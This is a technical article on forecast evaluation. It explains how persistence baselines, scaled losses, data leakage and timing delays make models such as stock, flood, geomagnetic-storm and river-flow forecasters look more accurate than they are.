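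Another approach is to correlate the predicted changes with the actual ones. This removes the last price, which accounts for nearly all of the correlation between predicted and actual levels. A model that copies the last price with small random deviations will have a correlation near zero. For exact persistence the correlation is undefined, because every predicted change is zero. Correlation ignores the scale of the predicted changes, so a model that predicts moves that are far too large could score well and still have a higher RMSE than persistence.

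Correlations of changes can mislead in other ways. Upadhyay tested a trivial rule that always predicts a return to the average price of the last 400 minutes. For the 30-minute horizon, the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes averaged 0.35 when he ranked them within each trading day, but was −0.03 when he ranked all days together. He then removed any real predictability by giving every one-minute price change a random sign, and the within-day correlation was still 0.33.

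The score is positive because all the forecasts in one day share the same price path. A price above the day's average tends to be followed by lower prices that day, so a rule that predicts falls from high prices scores well. But the day's average isn't known until the day is over.

Directional accuracy is the share of days on which the model correctly predicts a rise or a fall. Persistence predicts no change, so it can't serve as the baseline for this measure. Guessing by coin flip gives 50% accuracy on average, and always predicting a rise does better because stock indices rise on more days than they fall. Over 966 days, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a model needs to be right more than 53% of the time to be significantly better than a coin flip.

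Profits should also be compared with a simple baseline. In one of Upadhyay's daily tests, Kronos, a foundation model for financial data, ranked the next day's Nasdaq-100 returns better than chance, with a correlation of 0.116 (p = 0.015). Trading one small futures contract in the direction of its forecasts earned $4,682 over 349 sessions, while holding the contract throughout earned $13,587. The correlation disappeared in a later sample of 119 sessions.

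### Small improvements that could still matter

An investor might reply that a forecast does not need to beat persistence by much, since a slight advantage can be valuable if it lasts. Campbell and Thompson worked out how slight. They measured R-squared on returns, with the historical average return as the baseline. The value of a forecast then depends on how its R-squared compares with the squared Sharpe ratio of the market. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. When both quantities are small, the proportional increase in an investor's average return is about

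R² / (Sharpe ratio)².

For US stocks since 1871, the squared monthly Sharpe ratio was 1.2%. One predictor, based on the ratio of company earnings to share prices, had an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.43%. That could raise average returns by 0.43/1.2, or 36%, although part of the gain comes from taking more risk and the calculation ignores trading costs.

An R-squared of 0.43% lowers the RMSE by only about 0.2%, which would be 0.1 points out of 53 on the S&P 500 test. The squared Sharpe ratio also shrinks with the horizon, so a daily R-squared of about 0.02% would bring the same proportional gain while lowering the RMSE by about 0.005 points. The Diebold–Mariano test on 966 days could not have detected so small a difference. The reply is therefore correct within its limits, and Sitaula and Opitz's results don't show that the index is unpredictable. But the same arithmetic is also a reason to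 doubt claims of very accurate forecasts. Campbell and Thompson warn that return regressions with a large R-squared would be "too profitable to believe".

A model's failure to beat a baseline is also weak evidence that the series has no signal. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that flexible models make large estimation errors even in big samples, so their test scores can greatly understate how predictable a series is.

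Recent tests on single assets have found little evidence that models beat persistence, the forecast that repeats the last known price. Upadhyay fixed his analysis plan before opening the test data, which ran from January 2025 to May 2026. He compared 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market, and persistence had a lower mean absolute error than the model in every one. To check how small an advantage the study could detect, he also created artificial data in which each price change tended to have the same sign as the one before. If fewer than about 60% of signs repeated, even a forecaster who knew the rule rarely passed the significance tests. The study therefore could not exclude a small advantage over persistence.

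Noguer i Alonso and Franklin forecast the returns of five large US stocks up to 20 trading days ahead. Foundation models ranked first in 8 of 10 tasks, but most of these wins were only over other models. In a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test of whether a model beats the random-walk forecast of zero return, two results were significant, one for a model on Amazon and one for a different model on Alphabet (both p = 0.042). Noguer i Alonso and Franklin did not correct for multiple comparisons and describe these results as exploratory.

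Forecasts of many stocks at once give better evidence of skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, considers large panels of stocks the strongest case for machine learning in investing. *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) used foreign market signals to forecast the daily returns of S&P 500 stocks. In an average quarter, at least one of its four algorithms had a positive out-of-sample R-squared for 56.2% of the stocks. To match that figure, an investor would have to know in advance which algorithm to trust for each stock. The best single algorithm had a positive R-squared for 35.8%.

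Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, give the clearest example of a useful forecast with an unimpressive score. On US stocks, CatBoost, a tree-based model, had an R-squared between −0.25% and −0.03% and predicted the direction of daily returns correctly about 51% of the time. Yet a portfolio that bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest forecasts earned 42% to 47% a year before costs. Such a portfolio depends on how the forecasts rank the stocks, so it can profit even if the sizes of the forecasts are wrong. Spreading the bets over many stocks also averages out much of the noise.

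Trading costs take away much of this profit because the portfolio changes every day. Rahimikia and colleagues report that some models still had a positive Sharpe ratio when trading cost 0.2%, but none did at 0.4%.

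## Training and validation losses close to zero

A persistence forecast of the S&P 500's next close has an RMSE of 53.16 points, but the same error could appear in a training log as a loss of 0.00018. The loss is a squared error on rescaled data, so a small value means little unless the reader knows how the developer rescaled the series and how much the series normally changes from one step to the next.

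### How 53 points become 0.00018

Min-max scaling maps the smallest value in the training data to 0 and the largest to 1:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min).

This divides every residual by the range of the data, and so divides the MSE by the square of the range. If the training data span 4,000 index points, persistence has

RMSE = 53.16 / 4,000 = 0.0133 and MSE = 0.0133² = 0.00018.

The losses look close to zero in large part because they are squared errors. A loss of 0.0002 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.014, or about 57 index points, which is a larger error than repeating the last price would give.

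Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so it divides the MSE by the variance. If the variance comes from the same data as the errors, the standardised MSE is exactly 1 − R². Persistence had an R² of about 0.9946 on the S&P 500 test, which gives a standardised loss of about 0.0054, some 30 times the min-max loss for the same forecast. This forecast had a percentage error of 0.817% in the test by Sitaula and Opitz.

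Different features of a series shrink these measures. The table below uses the forecast that runs one hour late on a daily cycle between 90 and 110. Every row has the same residuals, with an RMSE of 1.85, and only the series changes. The scaling uses four weeks of hourly data. In the last row, a faulty reading affects the scaling but is outside the scored hours.

| Series | Min-max MSE | Standardised MSE | MAPE |
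|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cycle from 90 to 110 | 0.0085 | 0.068 | 1.7% |
| Same cycle, 1,000 units higher | 0.0085 | 0.068 | 0.15% |
| Same cycle, rising by 100 units over the four weeks | 0.00026 | 0.0039 | 1.2% |
| Same cycle, with one faulty reading of 300 | 0.00008 | 0.031 | 1.7% |

A high level shrinks only the percentage error. A trend shrinks all three measures, but it shrinks the min-max loss most, to about a thirtieth of its original value. The single faulty reading cuts the min-max loss by a factor of about 110, because one point is enough to set the range. It only halves the standardised loss, because the variance depends on all 672 readings. Dividing a series by its mean doesn't work for every series either. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize studies that rely on it for series with strong trends, where one average can't suit both the low early values and the high later ones.

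### What two similar curves rule out

Similar training and validation losses rule out overfitting in which a model memorises its training examples, but not a fault that affects both sets. A constant upward bias of 2 units, for example, adds 4 to both MSEs. A persistence forecast, which repeats the last observed value, has no parameters to fit and so can't overfit, and its two losses will be nearly equal on a series that behaves the same way throughout.

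A gap between the training and validation loss curves can also arise because the series is more volatile in the validation period, though on a chart it may look like severe overfitting. If an index typically moves by 16 points a day in the training period and by 40 in the validation period, the MSE of a persistence forecast is (40/16)² = 6.25 times as large in the validation period.

### Physics losses of one in a million

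A loss can also be close to zero because it measures something other than forecast error. In *Physics-Informed CNN-LSTM for Street-Scale Urban Flood Prediction*, D'Costa, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast flooding in Norfolk, Virginia. Its convolutional layers process maps, and its LSTM layers process rainfall and tides. It predicts the water depth in each cell of a 128 × 128 grid 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead. A detailed hydrodynamic simulation supplied 300 samples, half from a storm in 2017 and half from one in 2022. The researchers chose 60 at random for validation.

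The baseline model minimised the ordinary squared error between predicted and simulated depths. The other variants gave extra weight to errors in wet cells and added two physics penalties, neither of which uses the true future depths. The gravity penalty discourages water from building up in the uphill direction:

(1/4) Σ mean[ max(0, ∇Δhₖ · ∇Wₖ) × (∣Δhₖ∣ + ε) ].

Here Δhₖ is the change in depth from one time step to the next, Wₖ is the height of the water surface, ∇ is the slope across the grid and ε is a tiny constant. The continuity penalty applies when the average depth over a 5 × 5 block of cells rises by more than the rainfall allows. It also applies, at a tenth of the weight, when the depth falls too fast.

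Two variants had a further penalty for predicting water on dry ground. One applied it everywhere, together with a penalty that favoured fewer wet cells. The other reduced the dry-ground penalty by up to 85% in valleys and street channels. The table gives the results on the validation samples. "Street cells" are low-lying cells that the researchers identified from the terrain, without a road map.

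| Variant | MAE | RMSE | Cells predicted wet (truth: 9.3%) | Flooded street cells found | Gravity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.009 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 54.5% | – |
| Physics, wet cells weighted 10× | 0.016 | 0.035 | 29.6% | 84.9% | 0.0000008 |
| Physics, wet cells weighted 100× | 0.034 | 0.050 | 69.0% | 97.9% | 0.0000012 |
| Physics 10×, uniform dry-ground penalty | 0.017 | 0.060 | 7.9% | 17.4% | 0.0000005 |
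| Physics 10×, terrain-adjusted penalty | 0.013 | 0.046 | 7.6% | 39.0% | 0.0000007 |

The gravity penalty fell to about one millionth in all four physics variants, including the one that spread shallow water over 69% of the grid. D'Costa and colleagues take the low values to confirm that the models learned not to push water uphill, but they give no value for the baseline, so readers can't tell how much the penalty changed. The formula also produces small values easily because it multiplies two slopes by a change in depth (Δh). If each of these is 0.01, the product is one millionth. A forecast that kept the last observed depth in every cell would have a Δh of zero, and therefore no gravity or continuity penalty, however wrong it was.

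D'Costa and colleagues blame the spread of shallow water on the 100-fold weight. Suppose that a cell has a probability p of being flooded to depth d and otherwise stays dry. If errors on wet cells have weight w, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is

f = wpd / (wp + 1 − p).

For a cell with a 1% chance of flooding to depth d, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 1% of d without extra weight on flooded cells, 9% with a weight of 10 and 50% with a weight of 100. The loss therefore rewarded predicting some water almost everywhere.

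Validation loss followed training loss without diverging in every variant, so the loss curves showed no sign of a problem. The training and validation data also came from the same two storms. When the researchers trained the baseline on the 2017 storm and tested it on the 2022 storm, its MAE was 0.0172, twice its average of 0.0086 over three random splits. When they trained it on the 2022 storm and tested it on the 2017 storm, its MAE was 0.0104. The comparison isn't exact, because the models trained on one storm had 135 training samples instead of 240, and one storm may be harder to forecast than the other.

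The average error is also hard to interpret. About 91% of the cells are dry, so averaging over all cells can hide errors in the flooded ones. If the baseline's entire error fell on wet cells, its MAE there would be about 0.10, compared with 0.009 over all cells. The paper labels the errors as metres in some places and "normalized depth units" in others, so their physical size is unclear.

D'Costa and colleagues argue that finding flooded streets matters more than average error, because missing one could send traffic into water. The physics variant with a weight of 10 did best by that standard among the usable models. It found 61% of flooded street cells in the unseen 2022 storm, compared with 28% for the baseline, partly because it predicts more water. On the random split, only 26% of the street cells it marked as flooded were actually flooded, compared with 58% for the baseline.

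### A score for overlapping curves

Ngo, Chamli and colleagues (2026), in *Overlay dx*, score how close two curves are on a scale from 0 to 1. They draw a band around the actual series and calculate the share of predictions that fall inside it. The band initially extends half the range of the actual values above and below the curve. They narrow it step by step and plot the share at each width. The score is the area under this plot divided by the maximum possible area.

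If the steps are fine and run all the way down to zero, this score is a rescaled MAE. Let R be the range of the actual values. A prediction with an absolute error of ∣e∣ is inside the band for every half-width from R/2 down to ∣e∣, which is a fraction 1 − 2∣e∣/R of the sweep. Averaging over all predictions gives

score = 1 − 2 × MAE / R,

as long as no error exceeds R/2. Larger errors count as R/2.

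Ngo and colleagues tested eight models on hourly air pollution data from Beijing. They don't state the range, but with a range of 980, this formula reproduces seven of their eight published scores to three decimal places and comes within 0.002 of the eighth.

| Model | RMSE | MAE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees (an average of many decision trees) | 36.0 | 23.3 | 0.952 |
| Linear regression | 47.4 | 32.0 | 0.935 |
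| ARIMA (a classical statistical model) | 84.4 | 62.5 | 0.874 |

Linear regression's RMSE is 32% higher than extra trees', but its score is only 0.017 lower. ARIMA's RMSE is about equal to the average pollution level of roughly 85, yet the model still scores 0.874. By the same formula, a forecast of zero pollution in every hour would score about 0.83.

Ngo and colleagues argue that people without technical training find an RMSE of 0.15 or 0.17 hard to interpret, whereas a curve shows how many predictions fall within each tolerance. They also value the score's resistance to outliers. The curve is useful to someone who knows what tolerance they need, such as within 20 units of the true value. Averaging over all tolerances loses that information, and most of the tolerances may be far too wide to matter.

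The score resists outliers only in the errors. Each error is capped at R/2, so one terrible prediction lowers the score only a little. But one extreme actual value widens the band for every prediction. On the daily cycle between 90 and 110, the late forecast scores 0.83. A single reading of 300 among the four weeks of actual values raises that score to about 0.98, even though the forecast misses the spike completely.

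The study also includes artificial forecasts with delays, offsets and wrong amplitudes. It reports only how the metrics correlated across these examples, not how much each fault lowered the score. On any one series, the formula gives a delayed forecast and a biased one the same score if their MAEs are equal.

### Inputs that contain the future

Losses can also be low because the model received information that would not exist at the time of the forecast. Smoothing makes this easy to do by accident. Suppose a developer replaces each value with a three-day average,

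sₜ = (yₜ₋₁ + yₜ + yₜ₊₁) / 3,

and gives the model both the smoothed and the original values up to day t. Then yₜ₊₁ = 3sₜ − yₜ − yₜ₋₁, so a linear regression can recover tomorrow's value exactly, even on a random walk. The training loss will be zero, and so will the validation loss, because the leak is in both sets. Scoring against smoothed targets, as in some stock index studies, is a separate fault. Here the model's inputs are contaminated while the targets remain correct.

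Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Using a seasonal and trend decomposition algorithm to improve machine learning prediction*, measured this kind of leak in forecasts of the Yellow River's daily flow into the Bohai Sea. They trained LightGBM, a tree-based model, on the first 60% of records from 2009 to 2021. Its inputs were the last eight days of flow, with or without the trend, seasonal and remainder components from a decomposition method called STL. In the leaky version, they decomposed the whole test set at once, so a day's components depended partly on flow from later days. In the clean version, they decomposed each input window separately. The table shows R-squared, which hydrologists call the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency.

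| Days ahead | No decomposition | Whole test set decomposed | Each window decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.967 | 0.906 |
| 2 | 0.837 | 0.954 | 0.834 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 0.894 | 0.710 |
| 7 | 0.444 | 0.717 | 0.549 |

For forecasts two days ahead, decomposition seemed to raise R-squared from 0.837 to 0.954, but the gain disappeared without the leak. The RMSE was 211 with the leak and 404 without it. For forecasts seven days ahead, decomposition still raised R-squared without the leak, but by 0.105 instead of 0.273. Leakage explains only part of the difference between the two versions, because an eight-day window is also too short to show a yearly cycle.

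In this experiment, Wang and colleagues split the data before decomposing it, but the leak still occurred within the test set. Splitting first, as is usually advised, is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The inputs to each forecast must also be calculated only from data up to that forecast's origin.

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) found an effect of similar size in *Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting for Mountainous Wind Farms*, using 91 days of 15-minute data from a wind farm in Sichuan, China. They trained the same network with two sets of inputs, one from a decomposition of the full record and one from separate decompositions of the training, validation and test periods. Decomposing the full record, which leaks information between these periods, lowered the normalised MAE one hour ahead from 5.263% to 2.723%. The error was 29.9% lower on average over three horizons,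 and it was lower at every horizon in all five training runs.

Even the separate decompositions use later data within the 33-day test period, so Liu and colleagues call their main results "offline best-case". Splitting the test period into weekly windows made no difference, but one-day windows raised the average error by 0.951 percentage points. They treat this increase as an upper bound on the effect of the remaining leak, because short windows also make the decomposition coarser. That seems too strong, because the longest horizon is four hours, so for most forecasts even a one-day window contains the value the model has to predict.

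Without the leak, decomposition can make forecasts less accurate. In *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting* (2020), forecasts of electricity load and wind power were most accurate when the decomposition used the whole series. When the decomposition used only the data available at each moment, the forecasts were less accurate than those made without decomposition.

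Some developers cause a milder leak by cutting a series into short overlapping windows, each with its inputs and target, before they split the data. Albelali and Ahmed (2025) tested this in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, using an LSTM on daily temperatures. The leak lowered the RMSE by up to 20.5% in 10-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. With a simple chronological split, the effect was usually below 5%.

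Rescaling with the minimum and maximum of the whole series is also a leak, but often a small one, because it reveals only two numbers about the future. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), which covers eight classification datasets, scaling before the split lowered a standard accuracy measure by about 0.01 percentage points on average. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), based on 2,047 datasets, concludes that this kind of leak gets more emphasis than its risk justifies. Both studies used ordinary tables of data, and the second notes that priorities may differ for time series. On a series with a trend, the future maximum reveals how far the series will rise. The wider range also shrinks the loss directly. If later data extend the range of an index from 4,000 to 5,600 points, the min-max loss for an RMSE of 53.16 points falls from 0.00018 to 0.00009.

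### Original units and a baseline

The first remedy is to convert the loss back into the units of the series. For an MSE, this means taking the square root and multiplying it by the range if the data were min-max scaled, or by the standard deviation if they were standardised. A loss of 0.00018 then becomes an error of 53 index points, which someone who knows the market can judge.

The second is to divide the model's error by that of a simple baseline on the same data. Readers can do this even if they know only the scaled losses, because dividing all errors by the same constant doesn't change the ratio. With squared losses, they need to take the square root of the ratio, since an MSE 10% below that of persistence means an RMSE only about 5% lower. Developers can also draw the baseline's training and validation losses as horizontal lines on the loss chart.

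In *IND-Eval*, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026) use such ratios to compare forecasting models with a seasonal naive baseline on 187 industrial tasks from nine sources. The best model, Google's TimesFM-3, averaged 0.713. Its ratio was 0.354 on data from a metro train's air compressor but 0.924 on offshore drilling data, where it improved on the baseline by less than 8%.

Comparing a model with a persistence baseline doesn't reveal leakage, because a model with access to future values will easily beat the baseline. To check for leakage, a developer can cut the series off at a forecast origin and recalculate the inputs. Any input that changes depended on later data.

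## A magnetic storm forecast that ran late

A model can beat persistence without using any future data and still predict storms too late. In *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast*, Laperre, Amaya and Lapenta (2020) trained a network to forecast geomagnetic storms up to six hours ahead. It had a lower RMSE than persistence at every horizon and scored about as well as other recent models. They didn't notice that its forecasts ran late until they plotted individual storms.

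### The index, the data and the scores

Geomagnetic storms occur when the solar wind, a stream of charged particles from the Sun, transfers energy to the Earth's magnetic field. Strong storms can damage satellites and power grids. The disturbance storm time (Dst) index tracks them hour by hour, in nanotesla (nT), by averaging the disturbance of the horizontal magnetic field at four stations near the equator. The index is close to zero in quiet conditions. It falls quickly during a storm's main phase, to below −100 nT if the storm is strong, then recovers more slowly.

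Laperre and colleagues trained and tested an LSTM on hourly data from 2001 to 2016. Its inputs were the last six hours of Dst and of four solar wind measurements: speed, density, magnetic field strength and the field's north–south component. It forecast Dst for each of the next six hours. They tested it on every April, August and December and divided the other months at random between training and validation.

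| Hours ahead | Persistence RMSE (nT) | LSTM RMSE (nT) | Persistence correlation | LSTM correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 3.73 | 0.974 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 6.85 | 5.69 | 0.934 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 7.16 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 9.91 | 8.17 | 0.860 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 10.94 | 8.93 | 0.829 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 11.86 | 9.57 | 0.799 | 0.859 |

The LSTM's RMSE is 17% to 21% lower than that of persistence, but the baseline looks slightly too weak. The paper reports a mean error of up to 2.8 nT for persistence. In a continuous stretch of data, that mean error should be close to zero, because nearly every value serves once as a forecast and once as an observation. Without it, the LSTM's advantage would be 11% to 19% and would be smallest one hour ahead.

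### What the plots showed

Laperre and colleagues plotted three storms alongside forecasts made one, three and five hours ahead. The one-hour forecasts looked almost perfect, but the three-hour and five-hour forecasts showed the main phase about three and five hours late. The five-hour forecast therefore gave no sign of a storm until it had begun. The researchers concluded that the model "effectively fails in its objective", even though it was more accurate than persistence.

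Each chart covered only one storm, so the delay was wide enough to see. The RMSE didn't reveal the delay because it averages over all hours, and severe storms are rare. Dst was below −200 nT for only 100 hours in the 16 years.

Beating persistence doesn't require an earlier warning either. Suppose that a forecaster takes the persistence forecast and pulls it towards the long-run average ȳ:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = ȳ + rₕ (yₜ − ȳ),

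where rₕ is the autocorrelation at a lag of h hours. If the mean and variance of the series are stable, the RMSE is √[(1 + rₕ)/2] times that of persistence. Six hours ahead, with an autocorrelation of 0.799, this lowers the RMSE by 5%, yet the forecast is exactly as late as before. The LSTM improved on persistence by more than that, so it must have used other information too.

### Matching the two curves hour by hour

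To measure the delay, Laperre and colleagues used dynamic time warping (DTW), a method from speech recognition that aligns two series even if one lags behind the other or runs at a different speed. Let Mᵢ be the forecast for hour i and Oⱼ the observation at hour j. Matching them costs ∣Mᵢ − Oⱼ∣. The algorithm looks for the cheapest path of matches that starts with the first hour of both series, ends with the last hour of both, skips no hour and never goes back in time. It does this by calculating a running total for each possible match:

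D(i, j) = ∣Mᵢ − Oⱼ∣ + min[D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1)].

Laperre and colleagues added the rule that a forecast can match only an observation from the same hour or up to w hours earlier, so 0 ≤ i − j ≤ w.

The table shows a two-hour persistence forecast of a short storm, with w = 2 and a Dst of zero before hour 1. The last three columns are running totals.

| Hour | Observed | Forecast | Matched to same hour | Matched to 1 hour earlier | Matched to 2 hours earlier |
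|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | −60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | – |
| 3 | −100 | 0 | 160 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | −80 | −60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | −70 | −100 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | −70 | −80 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

For example, the forecast for hour 4 and the observation at hour 4 differ by ∣−60 − (−80)∣ = 20. The lowest running total of any route leading to the match between them is 40, so the new total is 60.

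Tracing the route with the smallest total distance back from the end gives the path, written here as (forecast hour, observed hour) pairs in time order: (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (4,2), (5,3), (6,4), (6,5), (6,6). The delay of each match is the forecast hour minus the observed hour, so the delays are 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 hours. Half of the matches have the true delay of two hours. The others have shorter delays because the path must start and end with a delay of zero, an effect that nearly disappears in a long series.

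The path is essential because the warping distance alone doesn't show the delay. In this example, the hour-by-hour absolute errors add up to 220 nT, but the warping distance is only 20. Someone who used that distance as a score would rate the late forecast as very good.

### The delays, and a network trained on changes

Laperre and colleagues counted how often each delay occurred along the path. They then retrained the network to predict the hourly change in Dst instead of its level, and compared the predicted and actual changes in the same way.

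| Hours ahead | Persistence: delay equals horizon | LSTM on levels: no delay | LSTM on levels: delay equals horizon | LSTM on changes: no delay | LSTM on changes: delay equals horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 35.2% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 42.8% | 48.2% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 7.4% | 35.5% | 42.4% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 6.8% | 30.9% | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 7.3% | 28.0% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
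| 6 | 98.1% | 7.9% | 39.7% | 14.7% | 1.3% |

The original LSTM's most common delay matched the forecast horizon in every case, including the one-hour forecasts that had looked almost perfect. The next most common delay was always one hour shorter, which Laperre and colleagues take as a sign that the model could predict about one hour ahead.

The percentages are less precise than they look. The matching rule doesn't allow for early forecasts, so random errors can register only as delay. Quiet hours count as much as storm hours, although a delay hardly matters when Dst is barely changing. The paper says w equals the horizon, but its table includes delays of up to six hours in every row. If the limit was always six hours, matches may have accumulated there, which could explain the jump from 28.0% to 39.7%.

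Training the network on changes removed most of the apparent delay but also showed how little the network could predict. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.630 one hour ahead, 0.393 at two hours and 0.168 at six. R-squared fell from 0.397 to 0.025 over the same range.

One hour ahead, the new network was more accurate than the original, with an RMSE of 3.22 nT compared with 3.73. The two figures are comparable because adding the predicted change to the last known Dst gives a forecast of the level with the same residual. For longer horizons, a forecaster would have to add up several predicted changes, and the paper doesn't report the error of the result. The network predicted later changes close to zero, so the summed forecast would stay near the last known value after the first hour or two, and it would probably still be late for a sudden storm. Laperre and colleagues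 consider transparency the main advantage, because the new scores no longer give "a false sense of accuracy".

### Correlating shifted series

A simpler check is to correlate the forecast with earlier and earlier observations:

c(k) = correlation of ŷₜ with yₜ₋ₖ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

An h-step persistence forecast repeats the value from h steps earlier, so c(h), its correlation with the observations at a shift of h, is exactly 1. If another model's h-step forecast also correlates best at that shift, the model is probably copying its latest input, as networks trained on stock prices do.

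Strong autocorrelation makes the peak hard to locate. For a six-hour persistence forecast of Dst, the correlations in the first table imply that c(k) rises from 0.80 with no shift to 0.97 at five hours and 1 at six. A real forecast also contains random error, which could easily move a peak this flat by an hour. Correlating the hourly changes of both series gives a sharper peak. The autocorrelation of the changes is 0.31 at one hour and about −0.04 at two, so for an exact delayed copy, the correlation would be 1 at the right shift, 0.31 one hour to either side and near zero beyond that.

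Wintoft and Wik (2018) had already used shifted correlations on storm forecasts in *Evaluation of Kp and Dst Predictions Using ACE and DSCOVR Solar Wind Data*. According to Laperre and colleagues, their Dst forecasts lagged in the main phase even when predicting only one hour ahead. Wintoft and Wik's models used only solar wind data, so they couldn't have been copying past values of Dst. A peak at a shift of h therefore shows that a forecast is late, but it doesn't show the cause. LASP, a University of Colorado laboratory, also uses only solar wind data for the live forecast on its page *Current Predictions of the Dst index, AL index, AU index*, so that forecast can't be copying past values either, but it could still run late.

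Cross-correlation can also show that a forecast that looks late in one plot is not consistently late. *Forecasting GICs and geoelectric fields from solar wind data using LSTMs* (2021) forecast the currents that storms induce in the Austrian power grid. In a plot of a storm in September 2017, the forecast rose too late at the first peak, but cross-correlation showed an offset of at most 10 minutes. The paper concludes that the delay was peculiar to that storm. One correlation over a long record can hide delays at individual storms, so it is safer to repeat the check for each storm or to measure the timing error of each peak.

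### How much warning is possible

Better training cannot remove all of the delay. The spacecraft monitoring the solar wind give only 30 to 90 minutes of warning (Billcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Extended Lead-Time Geomagnetic Storm Forecasting With Solar Wind Ensembles and Machine Learning*). Five hours before a storm, the solar wind that will cause it usually hasn't reached them. Wintoft and Wik put the usable lead time at the solar wind's travel time from the spacecraft to Earth plus at most one hour.

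Recent results for a related index are consistent with this limit. Waters, Chen and Owens (2026), in *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions*, forecast the AE index, which measures electric currents in the upper atmosphere near the poles. They report skill over persistence because correlation almost always favours the shortest horizon. A model that used average solar wind conditions had the most skill at 75 minutes, while one that also used measures of turbulence had about equal skill at 60, 75 and 90 minutes. In the extreme storm of May 2024, the forecasts timed the rises and falls well but consistently underestimated their size.

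Skill can also rise with the horizon simply because persistence gets worse. *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales* (2026) notes this weakness for drought forecasts. With the corrected baseline, the skill of Laperre and colleagues' LSTM rises from 0.11 at one hour to 0.19 at six, while its RMSE more than doubles.

For one-hour forecasts of Dst itself, *Robust Forecasting and Physical Interpretability of Geomagnetic Storms Using XGBoost and SHAP* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an MAE of 2.21 nT overall and 5.62 nT during storms, significantly better than persistence. The model relied mainly on past Dst in moderate storms, but the energy that the solar wind had already delivered mattered much more in extreme ones.

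The evidence for longer horizons is harder to interpret. *Multi-Hour Ahead Dst Index Prediction Using Multi-Fidelity Boosted Neural Networks* (Hu, Camporeale and Swiger, 2022) forecasts 67 strong storms and also does significantly better than persistence six hours ahead, with an RMSE of 13.54 nT. The method combines several models, which can include persistence. In the paper's example storm, persistence did better than the trained network during the main phase, while the network did better before the storm and during the recovery. An improvement in average error can therefore come from hours when a warning is less useful.

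Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Multivariate Functional Time Series Prediction for Major Geomagnetic Indices*, tested Dst forecasts on 2020–2025. Over the next six hours, their linear model had an RMSE of 8.41 nT, compared with 13.33 for an LSTM and 10.10 for Chronos, a foundation model. They didn't benchmark against persistence, although they say that persistence and a roughly linear response to the solar wind dominate the predictable part of these indices. In their plot of the May 2024 storm, the LSTM's 24-hour forecast reached its lowest values only after the recovery had begun, another delay that the scores don't reveal. Their linear model timed the fall well but underestimated its depth. Each forecast covers the 24 hours after its origin, so the fall may have come much less than a day after the last known data.

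Billcliff and colleagues instead start from observations of the Sun, since the solar wind takes one to three days to travel from there to the Earth. They forecast the probability of a storm within a 24-hour window, so a timing error of a few hours matters less than it would in an hourly curve. Their forecasts beat standard baselines up to 24 hours ahead. The model doesn't yet include coronal mass ejections, the solar eruptions that cause many of the strongest storms.

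## River flow forecasts with high scores and missed peaks

Hydrologists usually score river forecasts with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is the same measure as R-squared. It compares a forecast with a baseline that always predicts the river's average flow over the test period, which is easy to beat on a slow or seasonal river. A forecast can also have a high NSE while predicting flood peaks that are far too low, and an imperfect model gets its highest NSE when its predicted flow varies less than the actual flow.

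### An easy baseline

Suppose snowmelt raises a river every spring, and this yearly cycle accounts for 80% of the variance in its flow. A table of the long-run average flow for each calendar date would then have an NSE of about 0.8, although it contains no information about the current year. In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) therefore advise caution in comparing NSE between rivers with different seasonality. They note that several hydrologists have recommended using the seasonal average as the baseline instead of the overall mean.

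On a slow river, persistence is a harder baseline. Replacing the average flow in the NSE with the last value observed before the forecast gives

NSE against persistence = 1 − (1 − NSE) / (1 − NSE of the persistence forecast).

This is skill over persistence, calculated from the MSE instead of the RMSE.

Google's flood warning system for India and Bangladesh is an early example of how far the two versions of NSE can differ. In *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework*, Nevo, Morin and colleagues (2021) tested the system's river-level models at 167 gauges, mostly on large rivers, with forecasts up to 48 hours ahead. The LSTM had a median NSE of 0.987, but its median score against persistence was 0.67, with a range from −0.61 to 0.92. At a gauge with both median scores, persistence alone would have an NSE of 0.96. Nevo and colleagues say the high NSE is unsurprising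 because large rivers respond slowly and the models receive recent levels from the gauge and from others upstream.

Scoring against persistence also separates models more clearly. Replacing a linear model with the LSTM raised the median NSE only from 0.985 to 0.987, but raised the median score against persistence from 0.60 to 0.67.

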